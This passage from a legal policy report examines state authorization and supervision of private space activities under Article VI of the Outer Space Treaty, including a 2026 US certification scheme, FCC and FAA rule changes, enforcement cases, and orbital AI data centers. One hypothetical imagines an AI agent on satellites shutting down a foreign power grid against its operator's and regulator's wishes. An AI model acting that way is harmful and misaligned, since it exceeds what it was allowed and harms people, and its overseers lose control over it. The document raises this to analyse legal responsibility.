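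Few American missions are wholly unregulated, since nearly all need a launch or radio license, and the treaty does not require a single permit to cover a whole mission. The risk of a breach is greatest when those licenses do not cover the mission's main activity, as with the mirror on Earendil-1, or when a company launches abroad and needs no FAA review.

### Rival plans in Congress

Mission authorization is the American term for approval of in-space activities that no existing license covers. In 2015, Congress asked the White House for a plan. The White House's 2016 report proposed a system modeled on the FAA's payload review, in which the FAA would circulate each application to other departments and attach only the conditions they needed. Congress did not adopt it. In 2018, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department this responsibility instead, but it did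 not become law.

The dispute over which department should be in charge resumed in 2023, when House Republicans introduced the Commercial Space Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would certify the operation of American space objects. On the morning the House science committee was due to consider it, the Biden administration released a competing draft. It gave the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, authority over human spaceflight and the transport of goods in space, and left uncrewed activities such as debris removal and some manufacturing to Commerce. Under that division, it might have been unclear which department oversaw an orbital factory that sometimes hosted a repair crew. Neither proposal became law.

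Not everyone thought Commerce was capable of the work. Haffey (2024) described the House bill's certification as fairly "superficial" about the mission itself. Haffey preferred the FCC because the Office of Space Commerce was an inexperienced regulator with a budget of only $500,000 in 2016. Others doubted that the problem deserved so much attention. *Not Urgent, Not Important*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended strengthening the FAA's space office with user fees and more flexible hiring, and speeding up the launch licenses that companies already needed.

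### The certificate of 2026

In Executive Order 14335 of 13 August 2025, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to propose a process for activities covered by Article VI but "not clearly or straightforwardly governed by existing regulatory frameworks". Because an executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, the Office of Space Commerce designed a process it believed it could run without a new law. It published the proposal in March 2026.

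The Space Commerce Certification is free and voluntary, and covers one mission at a time. A company describes its spacecraft and plans, attests that the spacecraft is not a weapon, and agrees to report material changes. Communications and imaging satellites are not eligible, because existing licenses cover them. Other departments review the application for risks to national security, foreign policy, international obligations and safety.

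The process favors approval. The Commerce Secretary has 120 days to decide, or 180 if departments disagree, and must approve unless one of four grounds applies. One is that the company is unlikely to keep its commitments. The other three are serious risks to national security, to treaty compliance or foreign relations, and to safety, and these apply only if no condition could adequately reduce the risk. A department that wants a condition must explain why the risk is "specific and compelling" and why nothing less restrictive would work. If two cabinet secretaries cannot agree, the President decides.

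After approval, the Office of Space Commerce expects to rely on "periodic attestations, limited reporting, or other non-intrusive means". It would look more closely if the mission changed, credible signs of non-compliance appeared, or a new security or safety concern arose. It could revoke the certificate of a company that did not correct a problem.

Revocation would mean little by itself, since the company never needed the certificate. The Office therefore proposes to rely on other regulators' enforcement powers. The FCC, for example, could waive its own debris rules for a servicing craft on condition that the operator obtained a certificate and complied with it. Violating the certificate's terms would then also violate the operator's FCC license, which the FCC can enforce. This arrangement depends on each agency agreeing to it. Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes ‘Space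 Commerce Certification’ Process* points out that the proposal does not explain how agencies could legally waive their rules, or what enforcement powers the Office has of its own.

The certificate's stated aims are to streamline regulation and reduce uncertainty, but Swope (2026) warned in a CSIS analysis, *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, that it might do the opposite. That could happen because a company would still need its launch and radio licenses, and if the FAA and FCC kept all their own reviews, the certificate would be one more application. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) was milder, concluding that the certificate could help companies deal with the government but did not appear to be a complete solution.

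The Office's director, Taylor Jordan, accepted part of this criticism. According to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026), Jordan acknowledged at the July hearing that fully closing the gaps may require statutory authority the Office lacks.

The Office began a trial in August, inviting companies to express interest by 5 October. Its *OSC Releases SCC “Call For Interest,” Launches Pilot Phase* said the Office would be highly selective and would consider whether a clear path to approval might help an applicant raise private money. In November it chose four participants and published a draft application form for comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The pilot may be less strict than the proposal. The Office's *SCC “Frequently Asked Questions”* suggests that a completed certificate would likely include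 "recommended best practices" for the mission, which a company can ignore without breaking a rule.

### New rules for radios and rockets

While Commerce was designing its certificate, the two older regulators were speeding up their own licensing. On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted the order *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), which replaces its satellite rules, Part 25, with a new Part 100. Under the new system, which the FCC calls a "licensing assembly line", applications come in standard modules that staff can process faster.

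Part 100 adds a new category to the radio rules, the "variable trajectory" space station, for spacecraft that do not stay in one conventional orbit (Holland & Knight, 2026). It covers servicing craft, manufacturing platforms, vehicles that carry satellites between orbits, and missions to the Moon. The refueling company would no longer have to fit its craft into a category meant for television satellites. But the new category does not give the FCC a new power to judge whether the refueling is a good idea, or whether a lunar mission respects other countries' interests.

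Most licenses under the order will last 20 years, according to SpaceQ's *FCC overhauls orbital licensing with new Part 100 framework*, so regulators will have fewer occasions to reconsider an operator at renewal. But operators must also share space situational awareness data, which shows where objects are and where they are heading, as Bennet (2026) reports in *FCC Overhauls Space and Earth Station Licensing Rules*. Together, these changes probably improve supervision under Article VI overall, because regular position data can reveal a dangerous maneuver years before a renewal would.

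The FAA's proposals mostly concern the rocket. In July it proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for launch and re-entry licenses. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*, published on 6 October, describes proposed rules that would, among other things, allow electronic applications, combine three safety analyses into one submission and drop duplicate analyses.

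A month later, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced three more proposed rules in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, along with a minor technical rule already in final form. The proposals affect safety decisions more directly than the earlier changes. Two concern flight abort, the deliberate ending of a flight that has gone wrong. They would define when an operator does not need the ability to abort, let operators turn that ability on and off during flight, and clarify when they must use it. The third would let operators rely on a spacecraft's breakup when showing that its uncontrolled re-entry could not cause mass casualties. The department says safety standards will not fall, and it plans a larger overhaul for 2027.

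### Is lighter licensing enough?

Article VI does not set a minimum amount of paperwork. A license that takes four months, starts from a presumption of approval and costs nothing is still authorization if the government examines the mission and can refuse it. Under the FAA's proposals and Part 100, the government keeps that power over launches and radio. The treaty doesn't require environmental reviews, though waiving them may be bad policy for the coast around a launch site. The abort and re-entry rules matter more for liability. If the new calculations are too optimistic and debris kills people abroad, the United States must pay even if no one was careless.

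Light supervision can also be enough. Under the General Assembly's 2013 recommendations, a general duty to report is an acceptable method of supervision, and periodic attestations are similar. Attestations suit a small factory that stays in one orbit better than a refueling craft, which approaches other operators' satellites and could cause a collision before its next yearly statement is due. The Office of Space Commerce's promise to match supervision to the risk is sensible, but the office has not yet specified what riskier missions would have to report.

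The harder problem is that the certificate is voluntary. Companies have good reason to apply if they expect approval or want to reassure investors, but those that expect awkward questions need not apply. For their missions, the proposal provides only that Commerce "may work with" other agencies to keep track of them. Operating without a license is a crime under British law, but an American company that skips the certificate commits no offense if it holds any launch, radio and imaging licenses its mission needs.

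For most missions, those other licenses are probably enough to count as authorization if the payload review considers the whole plan. They provide weaker continuing supervision, because the FAA's role largely ends when the spacecraft leaves the rocket and the FCC oversees only radio and debris. The refueling company could avoid even the payload review by launching from India on an Indian rocket. Only Congress can make the certificate compulsory. If the company declined to seek one, no American agency would have approved the docking or have clear authority to stop it, although the United States would still owe other countries both authorization and supervision.

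## Has the duty kept private operators in check?

Private operators have mostly stayed within the licensing system, with few known cases of outright evasion. Governments check missions fairly well before launch but much less well afterward, when they depend heavily on what operators tell them. Most of the public evidence comes from four cases, all involving the United States, which has the largest private space industry and publishes many of its enforcement decisions. Violations elsewhere may be harder to see.

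### Swarm's refused satellites

In April 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the FCC for permission to test four communications satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter the size of a ten-centimeter cube. The FCC refused because it doubted that anyone could track such small objects reliably, which would make them a hazard to other satellites. Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space* reports that the satellites went into orbit anyway on 12 January 2018, aboard an Indian government rocket.

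The Indian launch avoided the FAA's payload review, which would have checked for the missing license. Spaceflight, the company that arranged the launch, left customers to check their own paperwork. *Bees in space* (Wagner, 2018) reports that the launch became public only in March. The FCC began investigating that month and found that Swarm had communicated with the satellites for more than a week from ground stations in Georgia.

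The FCC withdrew its permission for four more Swarm satellites due to launch in April. *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* reports that it also warned launch companies to be ready to take unauthorized spacecraft off their rockets. In December, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and to notify the FCC of its launches for three years. The commissioners had rejected a smaller penalty that their staff negotiated. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, O'Rielly (2018) thought even the larger sum was probably too small to deter anyone, but he expected the bad publicity to do so.

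Swarm was allowed to launch more satellites before it settled with the FCC. Henry (2018), in *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*, reports that the FCC licensed three in September and that they launched on 3 December. Swarm's chief executive said that the US Air Force and a private tracking company had consistently tracked all seven of its satellites, including the four that the FCC had considered too small.

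The United States was responsible for Swarm because the company was American. India was a launching state, so it could have been liable for any damage the satellites caused. Just Security argues that the United States did not breach Article VI, because it had a licensing procedure and had used it to refuse Swarm permission. It considers the opposite conclusion too literal a reading of Article VI.

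But even a literal reading helps the United States here, because American law did meet the requirement in Article VI that private activities "shall require authorization". The American record on supervision is weaker, because the FCC opened its investigation about two months after the launch.

### The undeclared tardigrades

Beresheet, a lunar lander built and operated by the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL, left Florida on a SpaceX rocket in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon on 11 April. It carried the Lunar Library, a DVD-sized archive from an American nonprofit, the Arch Mission Foundation. That August the foundation's head, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme cold and dryness. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* reports his explanation that space agencies dislike last-minute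 changes and quotes him as saying, "So we just decided to take the risk."

The FAA had reviewed the lander before launch. Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here* lists what the agency asks about a payload, including its size, owner, orbit, hazardous materials and intended operations, but no question covers living things. SpaceIL described a mission to land, send back pictures and measure magnetism. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* explains that the FAA assumes applicants answer completely and in good faith, and requires them to report later changes. SpaceIL apparently did not know about the tardigrades, so it could not report them.

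Israel was responsible for SpaceIL, and the United States for the foundation and the launch. The Verge reported that Israel had the final say on approving the payload. The FAA told the publication that it was looking into the matter but had no timetable, and the State Department declined to comment. Neither country appears to have penalized anyone.

The tardigrades probably did not breach the treaty's substantive rules. Article IX requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies, but dormant animals are unlikely to revive or spread on the Moon. According to TechSpot, sending biological material there did not break international guidelines either. The failure was in authorization, because two governments let the mission go ahead without knowing everything on board. The same review would probably have missed a more dangerous object of the same size. The Space Review's *The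 curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)* warns of "barely supervised" private actors, a description that seems unfair to SpaceIL but is reasonable for the foundation.

### A fine for a badly parked satellite

In October 2023 the FCC imposed its first fine over space debris. Dish, an American television company, had operated the satellite EchoStar-7 since 2002 in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up. A satellite at that height will not fall back to Earth for a very long time, so operators retire it by moving it higher, out of the way of working satellites. Dish's license required it to save enough fuel to raise EchoStar-7 by at least 300 kilometers. In 2022 Dish told the FCC that fuel was running low, and the satellite rose only 122 kilometers.

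Dish admitted the violation, paid $150,000 and agreed to track its fuel better. That was a trivial sum for a company with more than $16 billion in yearly revenue. Even so, the case is a good example of continuing supervision, because the FCC enforced a license condition two decades after the satellite's launch.

The enforcement came too late to fix the problem. There is now no practical way to move or refuel EchoStar-7, according to the FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, a set of slides for the UN subcommittee on space law in April 2024. The FCC found that Dish had not allowed for errors in measuring the satellite's remaining fuel. Regular fuel reports might have revealed this while the satellite could still reach the right orbit.

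The slides list three recent enforcement cases, against Swarm, Dish and L3Harris. L3Harris paid $100,000 in 2019 after a small satellite made 324 transmissions on an unauthorized frequency. By then, the FCC had had formal debris rules for about 20 years. It issued only one debris fine in that time, which could mean that operators usually complied or that the agency rarely checked.

### China's complaint about Starlink

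Another government invoked Article VI in only one of the four cases, which began in 2021 when China's space station twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions* (2021) reprints China's diplomatic note of 3 December. The first satellite had descended from about 555 kilometers to about 382, close to the station's altitude of 390, before the encounter on 1 July. The second was still maneuvering on 21 October, and China did not know where it was heading. Astronauts were aboard the station both times.

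China cited Article V, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts, and quoted the first sentence of Article VI. It asked the UN Secretary-General to bring the incidents and that sentence to the attention of all parties to the treaty. By citing Article VI in the note, China made clear that it held the United States responsible for SpaceX, though it did not expressly accuse the United States of a breach or ask for an apology.

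The United States disputed the danger in its reply, *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (US Mission to the UN in Vienna, 2022). It said US Space Command, which screens active satellites for possible collisions, had sent no emergency warning because it had not found a high probability of collision in either case. The United States also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact it or SpaceX before writing to the UN. *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (Zhao, 2022) reports that a Chinese government spokesman answered in February that the United States could not set the threshold for an emergency on its own.

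The United States affirmed its commitment to rules-based activity in space by governments and private companies, and did not argue that it had no responsibility for SpaceX because the company was private. This modestly supports the traditional reading of Article VI, under which a company's breach is also its government's. However, the United States never accepted that SpaceX had breached anything, so it did not have to say whether careful supervision would have been a defense.

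Neither side could easily prove its case. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that nobody had released the exact distances, that countries calculate collision risks differently, and that the UN office receiving the notes had no role in mediating. The United States had no national threshold at which an operator must move its satellite, so an American regulator had no fixed standard for judging SpaceX's maneuvers. Article IX's "due regard" requirement is too general to supply one.

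### No ruling from a court

No international court has ruled on a breach of Article VI. The Outer Space Treaty does not send disputes to a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have consented. The United States, Russia and China do not accept its jurisdiction in general. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, adds that without an agreed standard of care in orbit, a state claiming compensation for a collision could hardly ever prove fault. He proposes regular meetings of the treaty's parties to agree on what its terms mean. (Sandler also writes that the treaty does not mention private actors, but Article VI does.)

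The UN General Assembly can vote to ask the court for an advisory opinion, which would avoid the problem of consent. Such an opinion does not bind states, but national courts can draw on it. The Outer Space Institute's *Astro-ICJ* campaign, based at the University of British Columbia, aims to have the Assembly ask what states must do about satellites that brighten the night sky and interfere with radio telescopes. A few companies cause most of this pollution, so the court might have to explain how far their governments must control them. The campaign started after a UN committee failed in June 2023 to reach consensus on creating an expert group. *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that astronomers were still hoping for the court's help in September 2026.

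### How rare is evasion?

Wagner thought Swarm's launch might be the first publicly known unauthorized deployment since space law began, and Just Security described its satellites similarly. If so, that is a good record for half a century, although for much of that time few companies could reach orbit without a government's help. Most states with large private operators now have licensing laws.

Other cases may have gone unnoticed. The public learned of the tardigrades because Spivack talked about them, and the FCC learned of Dish's fuel shortage from Dish. A secret launch is difficult because other countries can detect a rocket, but an object hidden inside a declared spacecraft or an operator's failure to monitor its fuel is much easier to miss.

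The harshest criticism of supervision comes from Moriba Jah, an expert on tracking space objects, in *Authorization of Space Activities*, a collection of short notes by Aoki, Jah and Hobe. Jah thinks governments authorize missions quite well but guarantees that none can supervise them continuously. This standard is demanding because it permits no gaps in supervision. Many more governments could meet the General Assembly's 2013 recommendations, which allow supervision through a general duty to report.

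Jah's remedy is sensible even under that lower standard. Governments would refuse a license unless the operator agreed to supply the data needed to supervise it. That data could include the satellite's planned maneuvers, which military radar cannot show and which China could not find out in October 2021. The FCC's new rules on sharing position data are a step toward this.

### Do operators choose lenient states?

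Shipowners often register their vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for lower costs and lighter rules. There is little evidence that space operators do the same to avoid supervision, though a company's motives for choosing a country are hard to establish. Swarm stayed an American company and did not get a license from any other state, so it is not an example of this.

Aoki notes that some national laws cover only activities on the state's territory, or only those of its nationals. A company could in principle avoid needing a license by incorporating in a country that regulates only activities on its own territory and operating from one that regulates only its own nationals. Aoki adds that the company's home state would still be responsible for the company's breaches, whatever that state's law covers.

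Luxembourg, which lets companies own what they mine in space, is a more realistic test. Sandler notes that the Japanese lunar company ispace has a subsidiary there, but this is weak evidence that ispace wanted to avoid a stricter regulator. Luxembourg's law still requires authorization for mining missions, and the property rights and public investment the country offers could also explain the subsidiary's location.

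Companies also gain less from moving to another country if they still want to sell in a large market. The FCC applies its debris rules to foreign satellite operators that want American customers, so a company cannot avoid those rules just by getting its license elsewhere. The proposed EU Space Act would work similarly.

Liability discourages states from becoming lenient, but mainly for launches. If a careless launch company's rocket falls on a foreign city, the country that hosts the company must pay. A country that registers a poorly maintained oil tanker does not normally have to pay for a spill. The Free Press Journal's *India’s Space Insurance Blind Spot* warns that India could owe compensation for private satellites it launches for foreign customers. Its example is a collision in orbit, where liability requires fault, but its concern is justified for damage on the ground.

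The incentive is much weaker for a country that hosts only a control room or a company's headquarters, because it is not a launching state. Governments can also interpret the rules to limit their liability. According to Just Security, the Netherlands holds that a private operator's purchase of a launch does not make the operator's state liable. A lenient state would therefore do best to attract satellite operators and leave the launches to other countries.

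Fear of liability restrains governments only to a degree, even for launches. The only formal claim under the Convention so far is over Cosmos 954, so governments may regard the risk as remote. Britain and France both accept potentially enormous costs above the operator's share to attract or keep a launch industry. A poorer country could not absorb such a loss so easily, and might reasonably decline to host launches at all.

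### Would governments have licensed companies anyway?

Even without Article VI, governments had strong reasons to license space companies. They wanted to keep missile technology from rivals, protect people near launch sites and prevent radio interference. Companies wanted predictable permission that would reassure investors and insurers. A good record of licensing could therefore result from these interests, with the treaty adding little.

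The FCC penalized Swarm and Dish under the Communications Act of 1934, which predates the Outer Space Treaty by 33 years. International radio rules separately require governments to license private transmitters. The FCC cited the treaty in its warning after the Swarm launch, but it would have had the power and a good reason to act without the treaty.

A proper test would compare similar countries with and without the treaty obligation, but nearly every country with a substantial space industry has joined the treaty. Liechtenstein had a licensing law before it joined, which suggests that a government may want such a law for other reasons. Norway's early law suggests that the obligation itself can lead a country to legislate, since Norway had no commercial launch industry to regulate.

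In the United States, the treaty's influence should be easiest to see in activities that older laws do not cover, such as refueling satellites or working on the Moon. The treaty prompted several bills, the FAA's special arrangement for Moon Express, and the voluntary certificate, but Congress still has not required a license for these activities.

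## Does Article VI already apply to AI systems run in orbit?

Article VI already applies to satellites that carry AI systems, as it does to any private spacecraft. It probably also applies to training or running a model on board, but in a limited way, though this is unsettled. A state would have to supervise an orbital data center's activities, but would not have to approve every model a customer trains there.

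### From one chip to a million satellites

In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for data centers on the ground. Within weeks the company used the chip to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. In August 2026 Starcloud raised $250 million, according to Milbank's *August 2026 Space Business Review* (2026).

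On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC to approve up to one million satellites that would work as data centers. Three days later it announced that it was acquiring xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, according to Milbank's *February 2026 Space Business Review* (2026). One American company therefore develops AI models and builds satellites and rockets. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC in March, states that the satellite system is meant to meet demand for AI computing.

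The FCC approved most of SpaceX's plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. Five are American, and so far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the approved orbits are 500 to 1,002 kilometers up, while the application described orbits as high as 2,000 kilometers.

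The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the FCC granted radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX has no protection against interference from other operators, and it must immediately stop any transmission that causes harmful interference. It must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the whole million by 2040. The license runs for 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that the first satellite works. The FCC postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites in ways other than letting them burn up in the atmosphere.

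It is doubtful that SpaceX can build anything on this scale. PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that some scientists are skeptical. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the application. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of SpaceX's largest rocket, Starship. Even if SpaceX used all of those launches for Starmind from now on, each would have to carry about 490 satellites to meet the final deadline. SpaceX has warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

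### Is training a model in orbit a space activity?

Operating a data-center satellite is plainly an activity in outer space, and so is using AI to steer it. If the software steers the satellite into another spacecraft's path, the company has operated its satellite badly, just as if an engineer had sent the wrong command. The models that customers train and run on the satellite's chips are harder to classify because they have nothing to do with flying it.

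AI models trained in orbit could reasonably be left to the law on the ground. Making a telephone call through a satellite does not make the caller a space operator. Likewise, the engineer who starts a training run sits in an office, the data come from Earth, and the finished model returns there. A company could even split one training run between chips in Texas and chips in orbit, and it would be odd if only the orbital half needed supervision under Article VI. Even without Article VI, the United States could still regulate an American company whose computers are in space.

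But location already matters a great deal under Article VI, since a state is responsible for a company's satellite in a way that it is not responsible for a company's factory. The telephone call is also a weak comparison, because space is only part of its route. An orbital data center uses space itself, drawing power from nearly constant sunlight and radiating its waste heat into the vacuum, which SpaceX's filing gives as the advantages of computing in orbit.

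American officials have also described computing as something that happens in space. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes the FCC's order, which lists "servicing, manufacturing, and now artificial intelligence" among technologies once confined to the ground. The Office of Space Commerce named orbital computing as a gap in American oversight when it proposed its certificate for missions covered by Article VI. Neither document settles whether training a model is a separate activity under the treaty. Still, the United States would find it awkward to argue later that orbital computing falls entirely outside Article VI.

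The General Assembly has also linked data processing to Article VI. Its 1986 principles on remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from space, define remote sensing activities to include processing and interpreting the data. They make the states that operate the satellites responsible for those activities under Article VI, even when private companies carry them out. The principles are not binding, and governments had particular worries about foreign satellites photographing their territory. But the principles are hard to reconcile with a general rule that data processing is never part of a space activity.

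The more persuasive view is therefore that computing is part of what an orbital data center does in space, so the data center's government must authorize and supervise it. Not every customer would need a license, because the data center's own license could cover ordinary computing jobs, just as a space station's license can cover the ordinary life of its crew. The license could also set conditions on who may rent the chips and for what. A customer that rented thousands of satellites for months to train one model would be harder to treat as an ordinary user.

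The classification could affect whether a state is responsible for harm an AI system causes. Suppose an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, runs on American satellites and shuts down another country's power grid, although neither the operator nor the regulator wanted this. Many governments would consider such an attack a violation of sovereignty if a state carried it out. If the agent ran on a server in Texas, the United States would normally be responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable care. If running the agent in orbit is a national activity, the attack is an act of the United States under the traditional reading of Article VI, however careful the regulator was.

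A court might resist that result, especially if the agent could move between the satellite and the server in seconds. It might treat the attack as the relevant activity and decide that whoever launched it from the ground carried it out on the ground. The problem does not arise on the narrow reading of Article VI.

Even a broad interpretation of Article VI would cover an AI model only while it is being trained or run in orbit. A trained model is a set of files that a customer can download and run on the ground, where Article VI does not apply. A government might therefore have to supervise a month of training in orbit but have no duty under the treaty to supervise years of later use on the ground.

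### What the FCC reviewed

The FCC's review of Starmind dealt with radio interference, debris and the deployment timetable. Smith reports that the agency considered effects on the environment and astronomy outside its jurisdiction. None of the reported conditions concerns which models SpaceX may train, who may rent the chips or what happens if a model causes harm. The FCC's license for the satellite mirror Earendil-1 had the same problem, because it did not cover the mirror.

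The main communications channel uses lasers, which FCC licenses do not cover. Revoking the FCC radio license would be a clumsy way to deal with dangerous computing, because SpaceX would lose the backup radio it needs to control a satellite in an emergency, while the lasers could in principle keep carrying instructions to the models.

To supervise computing in orbit, a regulator would need to know who was renting large numbers of chips and roughly what for. It would also need prompt reports of serious incidents and legal power to stop a job or cut off a customer. It could not check much of this by observing the satellite, because radar cannot show whether the chips are forecasting the weather or running a cyberattack. Governments would therefore depend on operators' honesty even more than they do now.

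British law would allow a fuller review than the FCC's, because officials could examine the planned computing itself and attach conditions to it. In the United States, the operator of an orbital data center could apply for the Commerce Department's certificate but would not be required to.

*Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a study by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, makes several recommendations that a regulator could use, though it does not represent the institute's formal position. It recommends that AI systems processing personal data keep logs that explain their decisions clearly enough for human operators to understand and challenge them. For autonomous systems subject to the laws of war, it recommends reviews before deployment and human supervisory control, particularly in high-risk missions. It acknowledges that communication delays can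 make real-time human intervention impractical. Such delays are a serious obstacle on a mission to Mars, but a radio signal reaches a satellite 1,000 kilometers away in a few thousandths of a second.

The working group also suggests that agencies set thresholds for hardware performance and review the rules as soon as new hardware reaches a threshold. This is a good idea for a technology that changes quickly. But for a system like Starmind, the threshold would have to apply to the satellites' combined performance, since a million modest computers can do far more together than any one of them can alone.

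### When the developer is in another country

Starmind raises few questions about which state is responsible, because SpaceX is an American company that owns its AI developer and launches its own rockets from the United States. Other ventures may be less simple. For example, a Japanese company could operate data-center satellites from Tokyo and buy their launch from India, while a Canadian company writes the AI software and a Brazilian company rents the chips.

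Japan must authorize and supervise the data center because a Japanese company operates it from Japanese territory. India is a launching state, so it may have to pay if a satellite falls on a house, but it does not have to supervise the AI. Article VI assigns supervision to "the appropriate State Party", while "launching state" is a term from the rules on liability and registration. People often mistakenly assign supervision to the launching state. This makes no practical difference for Starmind, since the United States is both, but in the Japanese example it would make India responsible for supervising computers that Indian officials may have no practical way to control.

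Brazil probably has no separate duty to license its company for renting a few chips. Governments have not generally required space licenses from companies that only rent capacity on communications satellites. This would change if the company took control of whole satellites and decided how to operate them.

The argument for making Canada responsible is that a developer can have more influence than the operator over what an AI system does. Much of the system's behavior comes from training, and the operator may not be able to predict it. The institute's working group does not conclude that the developer's state is responsible, but it warns that AI's "globally distributed components" raise intricate questions about liability. It also suggests that systems which choose the timing or configuration of a launch could make the liable state harder to identify. This second concern seems exaggerated,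 because even if software chooses the minute of launch, a company still buys the rocket and a country still provides the launch site. The working group itself concludes that the definition of a launching state remains effective when spacecraft use AI.

Under current law, Canada is probably not responsible if a Canadian company only delivers finished AI software for a satellite, because the company is then a supplier, like the maker of the satellite's batteries. If the company operates the AI model from Toronto, sending it commands and updates, it is arguably carrying on a space activity from Canadian territory. Canada would then have to authorize and supervise that activity, whoever owned the satellite.

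These rules leave a gap in liability for collisions. Suppose the Canadian software steers one of the satellites into a South Korean spacecraft because of a hidden flaw. Liability for damage in orbit requires fault. If the Japanese operator tested the software carefully, the only careless party may be the Canadian developer, for whom neither Japan nor India is responsible. South Korea might then recover nothing under the Liability Convention.

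The working group recommends contracts that make operators responsible for risks during a mission and developers responsible for defects in design or updates. This is a sensible way to divide the cost between the two companies, but their contract would not give South Korea a claim against Canada. South Korea's best argument would probably be that the operator was at fault for relying on software it could not adequately check. If that argument succeeded, Japan would have a good reason to examine the software and the operator's contract with the developer before licensing the next satellite.

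### Could a data center choose its law?

A company might also register its satellites in a country with weak data rules. Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London calls this "orbital regulatory arbitrage" in a 2026 paper, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026). Ali argues that orbital data centers strain the treaty's rules on responsibility, liability and jurisdiction at once, because they store and process data outside any state's territory. The law governing the data could then depend on where the satellites are registered rather than where the users are.

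A company could avoid some regulation by registering its satellite in a lenient country, but its choice is limited. Only a launching state can register a satellite, although the company may be able to buy a launch from a lenient one. Registration also does not override the laws of the countries where users live. European data protection law, for example, can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever its computers are. Training a model is easier to move beyond the reach of these laws, because the company may not need any users until training is over.

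Ali proposes requiring a genuine link between a satellite and the state that registers it. This would make the state more likely to be able to control the operator, but the law of the sea already requires a genuine link for ships, and flags of convenience are still common. Ali's proposed compensation fund, which would cover more than physical damage, would fill a clearer gap. If hackers stole citizens' medical records from an orbiting server, their country would have no obvious claim under the Liability Convention. Ali also wants rules on which country's law applies to data processed in orbit. These would help with stolen records and privacy disputes, but a government would still need separate rules on which models a company may train in orbit.

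## Does international law already oblige states to oversee AI developers?

International law probably already obliges states to take reasonable care that AI companies on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. But no treaty in force requires a government to license those companies or supervise them continually, and a government that takes reasonable care is not responsible for what they do. Article VI does not apply, because it covers only activities in space. The duty of care comes from rulings on sea mines, pulp mills, seabed mining and greenhouse gases, so applying it to AI requires some inference.

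### From Corfu to the River Uruguay

On 22 October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible anyway in its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania breached that duty by failing to warn the ships, which its lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion.

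The court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters, but it inferred knowledge from other facts. Albania watched the strait closely, the nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. When experts sent an unlit boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, observers saw and heard it clearly.

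It would be harder to draw similar inferences about an AI company. Nobody can tell from outside a data center whether the computers are training a harmless model or attacking a foreign network, so a government could plausibly claim it did not know. If Corfu Channel were the only authority, a government might even lower its risk of being held responsible by not investigating.

Later rulings made it harder for states to plead ignorance. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the ICJ that Uruguay had authorized two mills on the river between them, where a 1975 treaty required both countries to prevent pollution. The court held that due diligence includes adopting rules, enforcing them with "a certain level of vigilance" and monitoring private operators. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea repeated that passage in its 2011 opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States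 with Respect to Activities in the Area*. A government that passed a good law but never checked whether companies obeyed it would therefore breach its duty of due diligence.

Argentina won only in part. Uruguay had broken the treaty by authorizing the mills without first informing the joint river commission. But Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had failed to use due care in regulating the one mill in operation, which a Finnish company owned.

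The court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may significantly harm another country, but it left the contents of the assessment to each state. The nearest equivalent for AI would be testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. However, the court was discussing industrial projects and shared resources such as rivers, so it is uncertain whether the rule extends to AI.

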